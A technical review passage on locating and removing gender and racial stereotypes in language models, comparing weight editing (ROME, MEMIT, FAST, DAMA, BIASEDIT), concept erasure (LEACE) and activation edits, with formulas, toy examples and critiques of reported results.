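One neuron in layer 29 of Olmo, which has 32 layers, raises the probability of "she" and "her" and lowers that of "he" and "his". Veloso and Schütze found it among the important neurons for prompts with stereotyped terms, factually gendered nouns and names. The neuron helps produce female pronouns whatever led the model to a female answer, so removing it would affect the pronouns predicted for prompts with "sister" and "Mary" as well as "nurse".

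As a group, the 50 neurons in Llama are likewise both localized and entangled. This doesn't show where the link between nurses and women arises. It could arise in a few early MLP layers or across many components, and in either case reach the output through the same late neurons.

A large intervention can also do little harm. Chandna and colleagues replaced the values on 3,000 connections in Llama-2, which reduced nationality bias by 35% for one sentence frame and changed scores on grammar and name-finding by only 0.01%. They tested different abilities from Veloso and Schütze, so the damage in the two studies isn't directly comparable. But damage depends on what else the ablated components do, and ablating a few shared neurons can cause more damage than ablating thousands of connections that little else relies on.

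## What do successful and failed edits show about where a stereotype is stored?

Unlike an ablation, an edit aims to make the model produce a particular new output. If an edit removes a stereotype, that doesn't necessarily mean the stereotype was stored at the edited site. Hase and colleagues' experiments showed that successful edits don't reveal where facts are stored. Failed edits are just as easy to misread, because the usual tools are designed to replace one fact with another, and a stereotype offers no single statement to replace.

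### The rank-one edit

ROME, Meng and colleagues' rank-one edit, changes the output matrix W of one MLP layer, which maps each key k to a value Wk. Suppose an engineer wants a model to place the Space Needle in Portland. ROME records k*, the key that the layer produces at the last token of "Space Needle". It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Portland" when v* replaces the layer's output at that token. Finally, it calculates the matrix that maps k* exactly to v* and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible:

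W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and the method estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia. The bracket v* − Wk* is the desired change in value. Any other key k receives a fraction of that change:

fraction = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The fraction is 1 for k* itself and 0 for a key that does not overlap with it by this measure.

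ROME therefore assumes that one key represents the subject and that one new value is right for it. Both assumptions are reasonable for the Space Needle. An engineer could also use ROME on "nurse", choosing a new value that makes "she" and "he" equally likely. But the stereotype about women in caring jobs covers many other words, each with its own key.

### "Nurse", "midwife" and "sister" in two dimensions

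In this invented example, keys and values have two dimensions. The first number in each value signals gender (positive for female) and the second signals medicine. The layer's matrix has the rows (2, 4) and (4, 0), and C is the identity matrix, so the overlap between keys is their dot product.

| Word | Key | Original value | After a rank-one edit on "nurse" | After removing the gender direction |
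|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 0) | (2, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| midwife | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| sister | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |

The edit changes the value for "nurse" by (−2, 0). The key for "midwife" overlaps by half with the key for "nurse", so "midwife" receives half the change and still has a gender signal of 2. The key for "sister" has no overlap, so "sister" keeps its full signal. Removing the gender direction instead of editing "nurse" corrects both jobs, but the layer then no longer represents "sister" as female.

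A second rank-one edit, on "midwife", brings that word to 0 but pushes "nurse" to −2, a male bias, and cuts "sister" from 4 to 2. No matrix can get all three words right, because the key for "midwife" lies halfway between the other two. Its gender signal must be the average of theirs, so if "nurse" has 0 and "sister" has 4, "midwife" has 2. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and can satisfy many more constraints at once, but they also handle far more words.

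All the gender information in this example is in a single matrix, so it is as localized as it could be, but the edit on "nurse" still doesn't correct "midwife". So if a real edit doesn't generalize from one job to another, that alone isn't evidence that the stereotype is spread across the network.

### ROME and MEMIT on stereotypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, compared ROME and MEMIT, which extends ROME to several layers, with their own method, FAST. They wrote stereotypes in the same form as facts, as triples such as (Mom, is more likely to, take care of the child). The table gives their results for BERT in percent.

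| Method | Gender: stereotype score | Gender: paraphrases | Gender: knowledge kept | Race: stereotype score | Race: paraphrases | Race: knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60.3 | 59.2 | 100 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 100 |
| ROME | 60.0 | 58.1 | 97.2 | 56.4 | 55.2 | 87.8 |
| MEMIT | 59.6 | 58.1 | 93.8 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 80.3 |
| FAST | 51.2 | 50.8 | 95.8 | 51.9 | 51.3 | 89.6 |

The stereotype score is the share of StereoSet items for which the model prefers the stereotyped option, so 50% means no preference. The paraphrase score measures the same thing on reworded stereotypes. "Knowledge kept" is the share of commonsense statements about groups, such as that mothers give birth, on which the edited model gives the same answer as the original. The "knowledge kept" scores for gender suggest a test of only about 48 statements, in which case ROME and FAST differ by less than one statement.

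ROME and MEMIT barely changed the stereotype scores on StereoSet. They did better on race in CrowS-Pairs, where ROME lowered the score from 62.3% to 57.2% and MEMIT lowered it to 55.2%, but FAST lowered it further, to 52.5%.

If ROME and MEMIT work on facts but not on stereotypes, facts and stereotypes may be stored differently. However, the paper does not explain how it adapted ROME to a fill-in-the-blank model such as BERT, or what new values the edits aimed for. ROME also failed on facts there. On factual questions, with a set-up taken from the research on MEMIT, GPT-J gave the desired new answer 21.0% of the time after ROME's edits, down from 26.4% before any edit. MEMIT reached 96.7% and FAST 95.1%.

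MEMIT worked on facts in GPT-J but failed on stereotypes in BERT. The two tests used different models and different measures of success. A fact edit succeeds when one answer becomes the most likely, while a good stereotype score requires two answers to become about equally likely across many sentences.

### Seven editors on Llama 2

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, tested ROME, MEMIT and five other editors on Llama-2-7B. They took StereoSet sentence pairs for which the model preferred the more stereotyped version and edited the model to prefer the other. The part of the sentence that the edit had to make more likely averaged about ten tokens, compared with one or two for a typical fact.

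Yan and colleagues also had a language model write three paraphrases of each sentence. The last row of the table gives the calculated result for a hypothetical model with no preference, assuming the different wordings are otherwise equally likely.

| Model | Edited sentence beats the stereotyped one | Edited sentence beats all paraphrases of the stereotyped one | All paraphrases of the edited sentence beat the stereotyped ones | Unrelated predictions unchanged |
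|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0% | 14.8% | 0% | 100% |
| ROME | 95.8% | 94.6% | 5.0% | 97.4% |
| MEMIT | 94.2% | 88.2% | 3.1% | 98.8% |
| SERAC | 99.3% | 98.0% | 2.8% | 99.6% |
| No preference (calculated) | 50% | 25% | 3–5% | |

Yan and colleagues conclude from the third column of results that edits barely generalize to new wordings. But the test is so strict that even an unbiased model would fail it almost every time. If three sentences are ranked against three others at random, the first three all come out ahead 1 time in 20, or 1 in 35 if the original stereotyped sentence also competes. ROME's 5.0% could therefore mean a slight improvement or neutrality.

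The first two columns show that the edits gave the model a strong preference for one exact sentence instead of making it neutral. This is expected from ROME, which inserts a new association without balancing an old one.

SERAC had the best overall results for single edits without changing the model's weights. It keeps the edits in a separate memory, uses a classifier to decide whether one applies to a prompt, and if so passes the prompt to another model. Its success is therefore not evidence of where Llama 2 stores stereotypes, even though the scores alone would make it look like the most precise edit of the three.

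### Many edits, and a model that stops working

Correcting a stereotype one sentence at a time takes many edits. When Yan and colleagues made as many as 929 edits in a row, the success rate on sentences they had already edited fell to about 40% for every method in this test except SERAC. This can happen when a later edit undoes an earlier one, as the edit on "midwife" undid the correction to "nurse" in the toy example.

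The edits also seemed to reduce bias on CrowS-Pairs, which Yan and colleagues had not used for editing. The score fell from 66.9% to 47.5% with ROME and 42.1% with MEMIT. But after the same edits, accuracy on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two choices per question, fell from 69.1% to 50.1% and 50.8%, which is no better than guessing. A model that can no longer tell sensible sentences from nonsense will also choose at random between a stereotype and its opposite. A cautious form of fine-tuning left both scores almost unchanged, at 68.6% on WinoGrande and 64.8% on CrowS-Pairs.

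Damage could also explain why edits for one kind of bias affected others. After ROME edited the model on 44 sentences about religion, the model reversed its preference in 38.5% of the pairs about professions, slightly more than the 36.4% for the religious pairs. Yan and colleagues had selected only pairs for which the model preferred the stereotype, so any disturbance that scrambles its preferences will reverse many of them. They interpret such results as generalization instead, which might suggest that different stereotypes are stored in the same place.

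### FAST adds neurons and leaves the old ones alone

FAST first looks for a decisive layer with a variant of causal tracing that changes a word in the prompt, such as "Mom" to "Dad", instead of adding noise. At the layer with the largest effect, the researchers add a small new MLP next to the existing one:

MLP_new(h) = MLP(h) + σ(hK′ᵀ)V′.

Here h is the layer's input, and K′ and V′ hold the keys and values of 1,024 new neurons. Training adjusts only K′ and V′. It minimizes the average difference between the probabilities of a stereotype and its counterfactual, plus two penalties for changing the model's other predictions.

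In BERT, tracing suggested that layer 11, the last layer, stores gender bias. Chen, Li and colleagues then tried FAST at every layer. Applying it at layers 1 to 5 hardly reduced the bias, and applying it at layers 6 to 10 reduced the bias but lost much of the commonsense knowledge. Layer 11 gave the best result, which the researchers take as confirmation that it stores the bias.

That conclusion is hard to accept because FAST adds neurons and leaves every original weight in place. Whatever stored the stereotype before still stores it, and deleting the new neurons would bring the bias back in full. The experiment only shows that layer 11 is a good place to counteract the stereotype. No later layer can interfere there, and the new neurons can adjust the choice of word almost directly.

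In other models, tracing also selected layers that are odd places to store facts, namely layer 0 in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Llama 2, and the last layer in GPT2-XL, with none in the middle. Extending FAST to more layers did not help either. In Llama 2, the gender score was 55.7% with layer 0 alone and 55.4% with layers 0 to 2, while the share of items on which the model preferred a meaningful word to a meaningless one fell from 86.9% to 81.2%. A single layer of new neurons can counteract a stereotype whether it comes from one layer or many, so these results are little evidence against spread.

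FAST's good retention of other knowledge depended on its training method as well as the choice of layer. Without the two penalties, BERT kept only 52% of its commonsense answers about gender instead of 96%. Fine-tuning the existing weights of the same layer, with the same data and objectives, also preserved only 52%. So even at the supposedly decisive layer, training could damage other knowledge along with the stereotype.

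The researchers also seem to have trained FAST on the same collection of stereotypes that the main score tests, which makes the paraphrase score more informative. However, the paraphrases stay close to the originals. For example, "Mom is more likely to take care of the child" becomes "Mom is more likely to raise the child". The group's earlier *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing* (2024) introduced FAST with the same scores for BERT, but did not compare it with ROME and MEMIT.

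### One edit for 299 jobs

Cai and colleagues adapted MEMIT to balance "he" and "she" across many jobs at once. For each of 299 jobs, they collected 20 sentences in which the model strongly preferred one pronoun. They then looked for values that would give each pronoun half of the pair's combined probability and leave other words alone. If the columns of E are the keys for the jobs, those of V* are the new values, and those of P are keys from ordinary text, the change to the matrix is

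Δ = (V* − WE) Eᵀ (EEᵀ + PPᵀ)⁻¹.

With a single key, this reduces to

Δ = (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (1 + (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where C = PPᵀ. This is ROME's formula except for the 1 in the denominator, which makes the edit stop slightly short of the new value to protect other keys. With many keys, the formula finds a compromise between all the jobs, instead of correcting them one after another.

Cai and colleagues edited layers 3 to 8 in five models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The gap between the two pronouns fell by 47% to 76%, depending on the model and dataset. These reductions average 59%, although the paper's text gives 71.4%. The pronouns' combined probability mostly changed little, so the edit did not just make the models avoid pronouns. Scores on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge also hardly changed.

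This result undermines one explanation of MEMIT's failure in BERT, that stereotypes are too spread out for this kind of edit. If they were, the edit should have failed on jobs as well. Cai and colleagues used almost the same method, but with a balanced target and 299 subjects, and removed most of the gap. Their models and sentences differ from those in the FAST paper, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the choice of target probably matters a lot.

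For ten gender-neutral jobs not included in the edit, the gap fell by 31% to 38%. This resembles "midwife" in the toy example, which received part of the correction for "nurse". The edit could also have weakened a general lean towards "he" after any job. The seven tests don't cover words like "sister", so they can't show whether the edit also weakened the model's association between such words and their factual gender.

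### Why the bottom layers worked best for jobs

Cai and colleagues applied the same edit to higher layers to test whether the bottom layers were responsible. The table shows the average gap between "he" and "she", in percentage points, for sentences about jobs.

| Model | Unedited | Bottom layers edited | Middle layers edited | Top layers edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23.4 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
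| LLaMA 7B | 24.0 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | 25.5 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 13.5 |

Cai and colleagues present this as proof of their tracing result, which also pointed to the bottom layers. A simpler explanation is that the edit acts at the last token of the job title, where attention heads in all later layers can read a correction made in the bottom layers. By the top layers, the heads have probably already copied the gender signal, so a correction at "nurse" comes too late. This explanation requires the bias to be present at the job token, but the bias could have come from the embedding.

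The middle-layer results support this reading. Those edits roughly halved the gap in GPT-J and LLaMA 7B, and reduced it even more in LLaMA 13B, without changing the bottom layers. They must have counteracted a gender signal that earlier components had already produced. An edit in the bottom layers could just as well be counteracting what the embedding of "nurse" contributes.

Top-layer edits could also make bias worse. On WinoGender, which tests whom a model takes a pronoun to refer to, they increased the gap from 12.3 to 21.0 points in GPT-J and from 13.0 to 23.7 in LLaMA 13B.

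### Removing a direction from several layers

Limisiewicz and colleagues' method, DAMA, resembles the last column of the toy example. As Yan and colleagues describe it, DAMA identifies the subspace that represents the stereotype and uses an orthogonal projection to remove it from the MLP layers most prone to bias. For a single direction g of length 1, such a projection has the form

W_new = (I − ggᵀ)W,

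where I is the identity matrix. The layer can then no longer add anything along g, whichever job the sentence mentions. Limisiewicz and colleagues applied this to several mid-upper layers of LLaMA and reported less gender bias with little loss on other tasks.

Whether the edit also removes the factual gender of "sister" depends on the direction it removes. In two dimensions, gender has only one direction, so removing it removes both stereotypical and factual gender. In a real layer, the two may point in somewhat different directions, or factual gender may also reach the output through layers that DAMA does not edit.

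A projection is better evidence about location than ROME or FAST because it cannot add a new signal that outweighs the old one. It only stops the edited layers from contributing along the direction g. If the bias shrinks and the projection hasn't disrupted something else, those layers were probably contributing to the bias, though they may only have been passing on a signal that began elsewhere.

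### A network that learns to edit

BIASEDIT, by Xu and colleagues, trains small editor networks to change a model's weights. One loss measures how differently the model treats a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. The editors use the gradient of this loss to change the output matrices of selected MLP layers. A second loss penalizes the editors for changing the probability of meaningless versions of the sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys".

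The edits brought the StereoSet score for gender close to 50% in all four models. In Llama 3 8B, for example, it fell from 72.3% to 49.2%. But the editors received batches of test sentences at test time and changed the model for each batch. The scores therefore measure how well the method corrects the sentences it is given, not whether one edit removes a stereotype in general.

Xu and colleagues tried to test whether the edits generalized by replacing the trait words with synonyms. The unedited models showed little gender bias on these sentences, with scores between 45.4% and 52.5%. Editing Mistral 7B moved its score further from neutral, from 48.2% to 58.2%. In unedited Llama 3, replacing words like "soft" with synonyms lowered the gender score by 27 points. Much of the measured stereotype may depend on particular words, or the synonyms may be so unusual that they hide it.

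The edits harmed language modelling more than the paper's description of "little to no impact" suggests. In Llama 3, the share of cases in which the model ranked a meaningful word above a meaningless one fell by 13.4 points for gender and 11.8 for race. Without the second loss, that share fell by 52 points for gender in GPT-2 medium.

Xu and colleagues found that editing the last three layers generally did less damage than editing the first three, the opposite of Cai and colleagues' result. They suggest that lower layers handle basic features of language, so changes there spread through all the layers above. They did not compare the middle layers.

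### Successful edits at incompatible depths

| Edit | Model | Stereotype | Layers edited | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | BERT | Group and description | Last layer | Tracing, then a test of every layer |
| FAST | Llama 2 7B | Group and description | First layer | Tracing |
| Cai and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Job and pronoun | 3–8 of 32 | Tracing, then a comparison with middle and top layers |
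| DAMA | LLaMA 7B | Job and pronoun | Several mid-upper layers | Tracing |
| BIASEDIT | Llama 3 8B | Group and trait | Last two | Comparison of first and last layers |
| BIASEDIT | Gemma 2B | Group and trait | Second to last | Comparison of first and last layers |

Differences between the stereotypes and models studied could explain some of this variation, but not all of it. Cai and colleagues reduced the link between jobs and pronouns in LLaMA 7B by editing near the bottom of the network, while Limisiewicz and colleagues reduced it by editing the mid-upper layers. If every successful edit showed where a stereotype is stored, this one would have to be stored in both regions.

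Early and late edits could both work because both regions contribute to the stereotype, or because the association arises in the early region and passes through the late one. In the second case, an early edit would change the signal near its source, and a late projection would stop it from affecting the model's choice of pronoun. The success of both edits therefore doesn't show that the stereotype is spread across the network. FAST and the middle-layer edits to GPT-J also show that an edit can reduce a stereotype without changing the weights that produced it.

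Failed edits are also weak evidence that stereotypes are spread across the network. ROME replaces the value for only one key, Yan and colleagues applied it to one exact sentence, and repeated edits interfered with each other. These problems would arise even if a single layer stored every stereotype. A failure would be stronger evidence if the edit gave all the relevant jobs a balanced target and left the rest of the model working, but still didn't reduce the bias, whichever single layer it changed.

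A fair comparison would also edit facts toward the same kind of target as stereotypes. An engineer could use Cai and colleagues' formula on 299 landmarks to make GPT-J split its probability equally between the right city and a wrong one, editing the bottom, middle and top layers in turn. If the results matched the pattern for jobs, the success of bottom-layer edits would reflect how information moves from a subject to an answer, and would not be specific to stereotypes. If edits worked best in the middle layers for landmarks but in the bottom layers for jobs, the model would be handling the two differently, though possibly because the words for jobs are shorter and more familiar.

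## How should the answer change the way a stereotype is removed?

An engineer can sometimes suppress a stereotype without knowing where it comes from, as FAST did by adding new neurons. How the stereotype is stored matters more for removing it, because that determines what an edit is likely to miss.

| How the model holds the stereotype | Intervention that fits | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
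| At one localized site | A small edit to that site's weights | Finding good evidence for the location | The tilt remains for other jobs or wordings |
| Along one direction at many layers | Concept erasure at every layer | Losing wanted information along the same direction | The tilt survives in a non-linear form, or general ability falls |
| In several redundant copies | Joint removal or retraining | Searching for combinations, or preparing balanced training data | Removing one copy changes nothing, or the tilt returns later |
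| In components that also carry wanted knowledge | Erasure that protects that knowledge | Leaving more of the stereotype in place | "Sister" becomes less female |

A small weight edit makes sense when ablations trace the stereotype to one layer. The engineer can then remove the gender direction from that layer's output matrix, or edit the weights toward balanced gender predictions for many jobs at once, as Cai and colleagues did. Neither change adds computation when the model runs.

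The engineer also needs to know whether each component strengthens or weakens the stereotype. In *Fairness Pruning* (2026), zeroing neurons that responded to demographic differences sometimes raised bias and sometimes lowered it. The selection score ignored the sign of a neuron's response, so it selected both neurons that strengthened the stereotype and neurons that weakened it.

### Erasing a direction at every layer

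If many layers carry gender along a consistent direction, removing it from one layer may achieve little, because later layers can add it again. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing such a signal from a set of activations. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers can't distinguish two groups any better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same average activation. For two groups, the formula reduces to

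x′ = x − W⁺u uᵀW(x − x̄).

x̄ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The unit vector u points from one group's average to the other's after rescaling. The formula therefore holds one rescaled coordinate, the one along u, constant and leaves the others unchanged. It moves the activations the least, in mean squared distance, of all linear changes that make the two groups' averages equal.

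The paper's procedure for a whole network, concept scrubbing, applies this formula to each layer in sequence. Erasing gender at layer 1 changes what layer 2 receives, so the formula for layer 2 has to use the changed activations.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a number in the activations is always 0 for jobs stereotyped as female, and −1 or 1 equally often for jobs stereotyped as male. Both groups average 0, but squaring the number separates them perfectly, and an MLP layer can compute something similar. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) address this in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* by looking for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions, not just their averages, indistinguishable.

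Removing a stereotype that is spread across the network usually means removing more directions, which can also remove useful information. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) treats the number of directions removed as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It removes 50 in its main experiments and compares this with removing 5 to 45.

### Karvonen and Marks on hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested a method closely related to concept scrubbing. They took 111 real information technology resumes, varied the names to suggest the candidate's race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against discrimination.

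With short prompts, the four open models' interview rates differed by race by at most about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones, or women over men.

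They could edit only the open models. To find the race and gender directions, they used short invented scenarios from an earlier study instead of the resumes. At each layer, they took the difference between two groups' average activations, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. They then changed every activation v, at every layer and token, to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

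where u is the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. They applied this to race and gender together.

In early trials, setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Setting them to zero can shift the groups' averages far more than is needed to remove the difference between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that male candidates average 10 along the gender direction and female candidates average 14. Moving everyone to the midpoint, 12, shifts each average by 2, while moving everyone to 0 shifts them by 10 and 14.

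The midpoint edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked on resumes that had no names but mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. This is good evidence that the edit generalizes, since the directions came from different texts with more explicit clues. Karvonen and Marks contrast their results with earlier work on race in two smaller models. That work removed about half of the bias and generalized poorly to new prompt templates.

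The costs varied between models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are for prompts with company details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
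| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. If two groups of equal size end up at the same rate, between their original ones, the average moves by at most half the gap. The largest average gap they report is about 12 points, so closing a gap of that size could raise the average by about 6 points, and closing one for both race and gender could raise it by about 12. The edit must also have made this model more likely to select candidates for interviews in general.

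The edit also doesn't meet LEACE's condition for erasure. Dividing by the standard deviations changes the direction, so the groups' averages can still differ after the edit, and a linear probe might still detect gender. This is compatible with Karvonen and Marks's goal of stopping race and gender from affecting decisions, and they say the model may still associate nurses with caregiving. Their success doesn't show that the signal is spread across layers, because editing every layer would also work if the signal came from one layer.

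Several studies from 2026 examine the same kind of bias but don't test this edit. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women when screening Japanese resumes, and that an instruction to ignore gender didn't reduce the bias in any of them. Removing the candidate's name eliminated the bias. This is much simpler than editing activations, but it wouldn't remove other clues to gender, such as the candidate's college. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) finds an advantage for female and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled ones. Editing the race and gender directions could leave the disability penalty in place.

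### When there are several copies

Ablating one component at a time misses redundant copies of a stereotype, so an engineer has to test combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly, since 32 MLP layers form 496 pairs and 4,960 groups of three. Keeping each suspected copy switched off while testing the next requires fewer tests. If the copies share a direction, the engineer can erase it at every layer without searching for them.

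Retraining on balanced examples also avoids the need to find where the stereotype is stored, because training can change every component that affects the output. But training may balance the model's answers by adding an opposing signal instead of removing the stereotype, and once the answers are balanced, there is no further pressure to remove what remains.

Ordinary training after pretraining doesn't reliably remove stereotypes. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. Gender bias about jobs fell somewhat, but the pattern across jobs hardly changed. In Mistral and Falcon models, the correlation between the biases before and after tuning was above 0.98.

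*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft by Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), illustrates how a model can give balanced answers while its activations still carry a signal of race. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model's decisions showed no racial bias, but its activations differed between the groups, and the difference grew through the layers until just before the end. Adding the average difference to the activations at sensitive layers reversed almost all decisions in some tests.

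However, the weakest addition tested was five times the average difference between the groups. As with the scaled patch for patient gender, this shows that the signal can control the answer when amplified enough, but not that the unedited model was close to discriminating.

### Protecting factual gender

GKnow showed that removing neurons behind a stereotype can also weaken factual gender information. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to prevent this by extending DAMA, their earlier method for removing gender information from mid-upper MLP layers. They replaced its erasure step with LEACE and added a rule that protects factual gender information.

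They prove that erasing a stereotype leaves factual gender intact if the two are independent given the activations and lie along perpendicular directions. They acknowledge that real models are unlikely to satisfy the independence assumption, so their practical method gives up this guarantee. It estimates how strongly each direction is associated with stereotypes, using 219 job titles, and with factual gender, using 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". It keeps a direction if the association with stereotypes is weak enough relative to the one with factual gender.

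The table shows how strongly pronouns followed each kind of gender for jobs not used in the edit, measured with the same coefficients as in the tracing study of LLaMA.

| Model | Treatment | Stereotypical gender (a_s) | Factual gender (a_f) | a_f ÷ a_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 | 1.33 |
| | Erasure without protection | 0.118 | 0.171 | 1.45 |
| | Erasure with protection | 0.128 | 0.187 | 1.46 |
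| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.32 |
| | Erasure without protection | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.62 |
| | Erasure with protection | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.27 |
| | Erasure without protection | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.87 |
| | Erasure with protection | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.49 |

With protection, the models kept 60% to 64% of the factual effect, compared with 47% to 55% without it, but they also kept more of the stereotype. The balance between the two barely changed in Llama 2 7B and got worse in Llama 3 8B, so a weaker edit might have done about as well in those models. Only Llama 2 13B shows a benefit in this table, and it is modest. On a separate test of which person a pronoun refers to, protection made little difference to how much stereotypes affected accuracy.

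Protection was more useful in translation, where languages such as Czech mark gender on many words. In a translation model, erasure without protection raised the accuracy gap between male and female forms in Czech from 2.1 to 17.7 points, but with the strongest protection tested, the gap rose to only 7.2 points. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 26.3 to about 22 points with or without protection.

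The edit to Llama 2 13B removed about 99% of the measured association with stereotypes in each of the 12 layers it changed, yet a_s fell by only about half. So either some of the stereotype reaches the output by another route, such as attention or the unedited layers, or the edit generalized poorly to new jobs. Limisiewicz and colleagues report that factual gender lay along a few strong directions and stereotypes along many weak ones, but part of that difference may come from comparing 219 jobs with only 26 factual words.

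Partial removal is another way to limit the damage. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, removed gender from image representations used to classify hair colour. Full removal cut their measure of gender bias from 0.114 to 0.035, but lowered accuracy for the group classified least accurately from 0.755 to 0.629 (chance is 0.5). Partial removal kept that accuracy at 0.752 but cut the bias only to 0.079.

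The rules in *Acmite* (2026) call for rewriting a response if it introduces irrelevant gender or reinforces a stereotype, but allow gender that the task requires. This fits the goal better than deleting gender everywhere, although someone has to judge when gender is relevant.

### Equal probabilities or the true base rate?

The case for equal probabilities is strongest when a group's share of a population has no bearing on the task. Most nurses may be women, but that is no reason to treat a man and a woman with the same resume differently. Sivakumar and colleagues appeal to a view called "We're All Equal", which treats differences between groups in a model's output as a structural bias to correct. They also note that the gender biases of Llama 3 8B resemble the actual proportions of men and women in different jobs. Making the model match those proportions would therefore leave much of the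 stereotype in place.

In medicine, giving men and women equal probabilities can be wrong. Women make up about 76% of people with multiple sclerosis in the United States, so if there are as many men as women in the population, women are about 3.2 times as likely as men to have it. Treating the risks as equal would ignore useful evidence. But the model's own figure for women's share of cases, 94%, would put the ratio at almost 16, and relying on it could delay diagnosis in men.

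The better target depends on the use, even for the same model. Equal treatment is better for decisions about people when gender is irrelevant, and when the model has to choose between "he" and "she" after "nurse". The base rate is better for describing a typical set of patients, but it varies by population, so an American figure from 2010 may be wrong for a hospital in another country.

### How large a change does multiple sclerosis need?

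The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are useful here because adding to a model's score for "female" raises its log-odds by the same amount. For the three shares of women:

- 94% gives ln(0.94 / 0.06) = 2.75
- 76% gives ln(0.76 / 0.24) = 1.15
- 50% gives 0

Matching the base rate therefore requires lowering the log-odds by 1.6, and making the probabilities equal requires lowering them by 2.75. If the 94% came from sampling at a temperature of 0.7, the changes to the model's own scores would be smaller, about 1.1 and 1.9. The patch that Ahsan and colleagues inserted can't be adjusted this way, because once it was strong enough to work, it made every patient male.

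Even a well-calibrated change for multiple sclerosis would be wrong for other illnesses. Sarcoidosis shows this, using Ahsan and colleagues' figures.

| | Multiple sclerosis | Sarcoidosis |
|---|---|---|
| Women among the model's patients | 94% | 98% |
| Women among patients in US studies | 76% | 64% |
| Reduction in log-odds needed for the base rate | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Reduction in log-odds needed for equal probabilities | 2.75 | 3.9 |
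| Women after a reduction of 1.6 | 76% | 91% |
| Women after a reduction of 2.75 | 50% | 76% |

The same problem arises across prompts. If one wording produces 99% women and another 89%, the average is 94%. Lowering the log-odds by 1.6 for each wording gives a new average of about 79%, whereas applying the same change directly to the 94% average gives about 76%.

Erasing gender entirely is also a poor way to match base rates, because each illness needs its own target. If the name of an illness could no longer affect the patient's gender, the model would describe the same share of women for every illness, including prostate cancer. Someone who only wants realistic descriptions can leave the model unedited and state the patient's gender in the prompt, choosing "female" at random 76% of the time.

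### Tests for a claim of removal

A test of the edit should use jobs, groups and sentence frames that played no part in making it. Jahan used the same benchmark to choose attention heads, estimate the directions to remove and measure the result, so the reduction in stereotyping may not carry over to other text. Karvonen and Marks's experiment with colleges is a better test because it replaces the original clue with a different kind.

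Averages alone can't show whether a stereotype has been removed, because opposite errors can cancel out. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared summaries of the same resume under eight names. When models judged candidates only from the evaluative sentence in each summary, the consistent gap between groups disappeared, but scores for the same resume still changed with the name. A test should therefore count how many individual decisions change between names from different groups, and compare this with how many change between two names from the same group.

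A test of stereotype removal should check whether the model keeps factual gender, using words such as "sister", people whose gender the text has already given, and languages with grammatical gender. It should also compare the edit with a weaker one that leaves the same amount of stereotype. Otherwise, a method may seem to protect factual gender only because it changes less. Researchers should test general ability separately. For example, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) erases information about syntax, then tests word-by-word translation, which doesn't need syntax, and finds only a slight decline.

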